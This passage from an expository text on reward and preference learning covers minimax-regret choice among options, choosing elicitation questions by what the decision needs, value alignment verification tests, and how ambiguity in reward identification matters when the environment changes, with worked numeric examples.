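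The job example shows how this can affect a decision. Suppose every past pair had one of the three difference vectors the person has already answered about. The true weights and (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) then give the same ranking for every past pair. A new menu offers job A, which scores 6 for pay, 2 for free time and 2 for short commute, and job B, which scores 4, 6 and 3.

| Weights | (1, −1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) | Utility of A | Utility of B |
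|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 4.20 | 4.45 |
| (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 5.60 | 4.11 |

An analyst who used the second vector would recommend A, although the person would be better off with B. The loss is 0.25, but it can grow when someone designs options to score well under the wrong weights. Suppose an employer can afford either 10 more points of pay or 30 more points of free time. Under the second vector, these are worth 9.0 and 2.1, so the employer raises pay. Under the true weights, they are worth 5.5 and 9.0, so the person is 3.5 worse off than with the extra free time, and doubling the budget would double that loss.

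Recovering the weights protects against this on any menu. Suppose an estimate ŵ is within ε of w*, c is the best option under ŵ, and b is the best under w*. The person's loss from getting c is

w*·(b − c) = ŵ·(b − c) + (w* − ŵ)·(b − c) ≤ ε|b − c|,

because ŵ·(b − c) cannot be positive. With ε = 0.01, the employer's choice could cost the person at most about 0.32. Zilberstein and colleagues wanted weights that would still apply if the donor supply, the patients or clinical practice changed. They therefore asked about hypothetical outcomes, which no current policy had to be able to produce.

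### Choosing with a set of weights

An analyst who cannot recover the weights can still choose an option by considering the whole feasible set. An option's *regret* under a weight vector is the utility the person loses by getting that option instead of the best one on the menu. (This differs from the regret of a trajectory segment.) Under the *minimax-regret rule*, the analyst chooses the option whose greatest regret over the feasible set is smallest. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) traces the rule to Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

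For two options, the utility difference is linear in the weights, so each option's greatest regret occurs at a corner of the feasible set.

| Corner | Utility of A | Utility of B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 4 | 4.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A's greatest regret is 1 and B's is 2, so the analyst picks A, even though B is better under the true weights. The rule limits the loss to 1 but does not always select the best option. The actual loss here is 0.25.

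Another rule, *maximin*, is to choose the option with the highest worst-case utility. It gives a tie here, because the lowest utility of each job is 4. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret because it penalizes an option for low utility only if another option would have done better under the same weights.

However, regret depends on how the analyst scales the weights. If the weight on pay is fixed at 1, the corners become (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1/2, 1/2), and the greatest regret is 2 for both jobs. The analyst should choose a scale on which losses under different weights are comparable, such as money. Only a greatest regret of zero means the same thing on every scale. *RIGA* (2023) notes that an option with zero greatest regret is certain to be optimal for the person.

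### Asking only what the decision needs

The obvious way to settle the choice is to ask the person to compare A and B. But a simpler question would also do it, namely whether the person would give up two points of free time for one point of pay. The person narrowly refuses. The difference between B and A is

(−2, 4, 1) = 2(−1, 2, 0) + (0, 0, 1),

so the refusal and a non-negative weight on commute together imply that B is at least as good as A. Had the person accepted, A's greatest regret would have fallen to 0.25, but the choice would have remained open.

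The table compares this question with the two from the earlier discussion of cutting through a centre. The person refuses every trade in the table.

| Trade the person refuses | Share of the area left | Greatest regret of A | Greatest regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| gain 1 free time, lose 3 commute | 1/2 | 0.625 | 2 |
| gain 1 pay, lose 2 free time and 2 commute | 5/9 | 1 | 0.5 |
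| gain 1 pay, lose 2 free time | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| take A instead of B | 11/27 | 1 | 0 |

The first trade removes half the area, but the recommendation remains A. The second removes less area but changes the recommendation to B, with a loss of at most 0.5. An analyst with a decision to make should therefore choose questions by how much they could reduce the greatest regret, and stop once that regret is acceptable.

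Regan and Boutilier tested this approach on simulated sequential tasks with 10 states and 5 actions. Each of the 50 rewards was known only to lie in some interval, and each question asked whether one reward was above its interval's midpoint. One strategy always halved the widest interval. The other gave more weight to rewards that would be received often under the current policy or under the rival policy against which its regret was greatest.

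The first strategy reduced the total length of the intervals to 15.6% of the original. The second left 67.8% of the length, but it reduced regret faster and brought it to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. It usually found a near-optimal policy within 50 questions and needed the remaining questions to prove that the policy was good. In a larger task about allocating computing resources, the second strategy brought regret almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the 900 rewards.

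Skipping comparisons that the current decision does not need may leave too much uncertainty for the next one. After the person refuses to give up two points of free time for one of pay, B has zero regret in the choice between A and B. But suppose the person can now have either 10 more points of free time or 30 more points of short commute. Under the weights that remain possible, each option has a greatest regret of 5.

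Precise weights are sometimes unnecessary because one of the available options is better on nearly every objective. Zilberstein and colleagues optimised a heart-allocation policy for the average weights of 26 participants and simulated it on data from April to December 2019. It did better than the existing US policy on five of the six objectives, including life years gained and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients, but worse on the distance hearts travelled. Anyone with non-negative weights would therefore prefer the new policy unless distance mattered enough to them to outweigh the gains on the other five objectives, and participants gave distance an average weight of only 0.04.

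Choosing between the optimised policy and a simpler one requires more knowledge of the weights. The simpler policy, which always picked the patient with the highest predicted gain in life years, achieved 92% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 95% for the optimised policy and 66% for the existing one. Under the simpler policy, 56.2% of patients who were hard to match for biological reasons received a transplant, compared with 59.5% under the optimised policy. How much that difference matters depends on the weight given to transplants for these patients.

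### Testing another agent's values

A person may also want to know whether a robot will act as they wish, without needing to know its exact weights. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) design a short test for this in *Value Alignment Verification*, first circulated in 2020. They assume that the person's and the robot's reward functions are weighted sums of the same features, and that the robot acts optimally under its own.

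The robot is aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward function is also optimal under the person's. The reward functions that meet this condition form the *aligned reward set*. It is not enough for the person's preferred policy to be optimal for the robot, because if the robot's weights are all zero, every policy is optimal, including harmful ones.

To build the test, Brown and colleagues pair every action that is best for the person in each state with every action that is not. For each pair, they calculate the difference x in expected discounted feature totals, assuming the person's optimal policy is followed afterwards. A robot with weights w′ passes if w′·x > 0 for every pair. The passing weights therefore form an intersection of half-spaces, as the feasible set does.

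A robot that passes the test is guaranteed to be aligned in that environment, but an aligned robot can still fail the test. Suppose the person likes routes 1 and 2 equally and route 3 less. A robot that ranks the routes 1, 3, 2 always takes route 1, which is fine with the person, but it fails the test because it prefers route 3 to route 2.

Most of the half-space constraints are usually redundant, so Brown and colleagues remove near-duplicates and then use linear programs to drop each constraint that the others imply. In one small grid, the person's reward function gives 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for an ordinary cell and −50 for water. Two comparisons are enough for the test. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more ordinary cells, and the other checks that it would rather cross ordinary cells than water.

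This guarantee holds only if the robot reports its weights, rewards or preferences. A tester who can only watch its actions can never be certain after finitely many observations, because a robot that acts at random might happen to choose well every time.

In experiments on random grids, the exact tests caught every misaligned robot. The experiments included no aligned robots, so they do not show how often an aligned one would fail the tests. Tests based on watching actions sometimes passed misaligned robots. One of these checked the states where the person's best action was much better than the average action, and it needed more questions as the grids grew, even when the number of features stayed the same.

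Brown and colleagues also built tests for a driving simulation without knowing the person's weights. They collected answers from a simulated person, dropped comparisons that seemed too close, and removed redundant ones. The best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one of them used only six of the original 100 questions. But a candidate counted as aligned if it agreed with the true reward function on a larger set of comparisons from the same source, so the result is evidence about predicting answers rather than about how a car would drive.

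A pilot study using the researchers' own preferences reached at most 72% accuracy on a set chosen to be roughly balanced, where guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers decided which reward functions were aligned by checking whether a trajectory looked reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified because it leaves out states that a reasonable driver rarely reaches.

All these tests apply to one environment. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build environments can use just two to test a robot for every environment with the same states and rewards. Suppose the person's rewards depend only on the state and range from 0 to 1, and one state has a reward of 0.6. The robot can stay there forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. An aligned robot should stay if the chance of the best state is 55% and gamble if the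 chance is 65%. If the robot makes both choices, its reward for the state is between 0.55 and 0.65 when its rewards are also scaled from 0 to 1.

One environment offers the less attractive gamble in every state, and the other offers the more attractive one. If the robot's rewards are all within 0.05 of the person's and the discount factor is at most 0.9, the robot's policy lowers the person's return by at most 1, where the highest possible return is 10. Although there are only two environments, the tester has to see the robot's choice in every state, which means 196 choices when there are 100 states. The test works everywhere because it uses near ties on both sides to recover the rewards.

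The later *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) reviews the test but uses other methods to check its own robots. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) drops the assumption of a linear reward function. It treats alignment as a hidden hypothesis about how an agent would act given any history of interaction and any other information it has. Without further assumptions, two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour in every test can still differ outside the tests.

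### Which ambiguities a later task tolerates

Skalse and colleagues give a general condition for when ambiguity is harmless. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce with unlimited observations, and let g(R) be what the analyst wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The data are sufficient if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all reward functions R₁ and R₂. In other words, any two reward functions that the data cannot distinguish must give the same result.

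If the goal is an optimal policy in a fixed environment, Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes to the reward function are harmless. R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if there is a function Ψ of the state such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Here S′ is the random next state, and Ψ(s) is the best expected return from s under R₂. The permitted changes include multiplying all rewards by a positive number and potential shaping. They also include making bad actions even worse, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average.

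Comparisons of complete trajectories with Bradley–Terry noise meet the condition, because neither potential shaping nor the rewards of unreachable transitions affect what an optimal agent does from its starting states. Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories reveal the best trajectory, which is enough if nothing happens by chance but may not be enough otherwise, as the earlier gamble showed.

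How much uncertainty is acceptable also depends on why the analyst wants the reward function. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that someone who only wants to imitate an expert can use inferred preferences that differ from the expert's true ones, as long as they help with the imitation. Understanding the expert's motives requires the true preferences.

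### When the environment changes

An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can cause bad decisions in another. If a door was locked in every trajectory that people compared, their answers give no information about the reward for entering the room behind it. The true reward might be −5, but an estimate of +20 would fit the data equally well, and that error would have no effect until someone unlocked the door.

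A change in probabilities can be enough, even if every outcome was already possible. Suppose a delivery robot can wait, for a reward of 0, or try a shortcut that is open half the time. The table shows the true rewards and a second set that gives trying the shortcut the same average reward.

| | True rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut open | 3 | −4 |
| Shortcut blocked | −1 | 6 |
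| Average when open 50% of the time | 1 | 1 |
| Average when open 90% of the time | 2.6 | −3.0 |

In the original environment, both sets of rewards make trying the shortcut the best action. Repairs that keep the shortcut open 90% of the time make it more useful, but a robot with the alternative rewards then stops using it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data leave this kind of ambiguity, the expected reward of an action in the new environment could be any number wherever the new probabilities differ from the old ones. The result covers every kind of data that could be calculated from the expected returns of actions, including demonstrations of optimal behaviour. It also covers comparisons of segments by regret, because regret is a difference between expected returns.

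Comparing complete trajectories by their return avoids this problem. People could compare a trajectory in which the shortcut was open with an otherwise identical one in which it was blocked, and their answers would rule out the alternative rewards. The theorem also applies only when rewards depend on the outcome of an action. If they depend only on the state and the action, reward can't be moved between outcomes.

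Potential shaping still preserves the optimal policy when the transition probabilities change, but it can change which policy is optimal when the discount factor changes. In the earlier three-state example, lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.2 made the direct route better under the original rewards. Under the first shaped version, the route through the middle is still better, with a return of 2 compared with 1 for the direct route.

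Skalse and colleagues suggest reducing such ambiguities by combining data from several environments. In the shortcut example, let a be the reward when the shortcut is open and b the reward when it is blocked. If the analyst knows the average reward in each environment, then 0.5a + 0.5b = 1 and 0.9a + 0.1b = 2.6. The only solution is a = 3 and b = −1, which are the true rewards.
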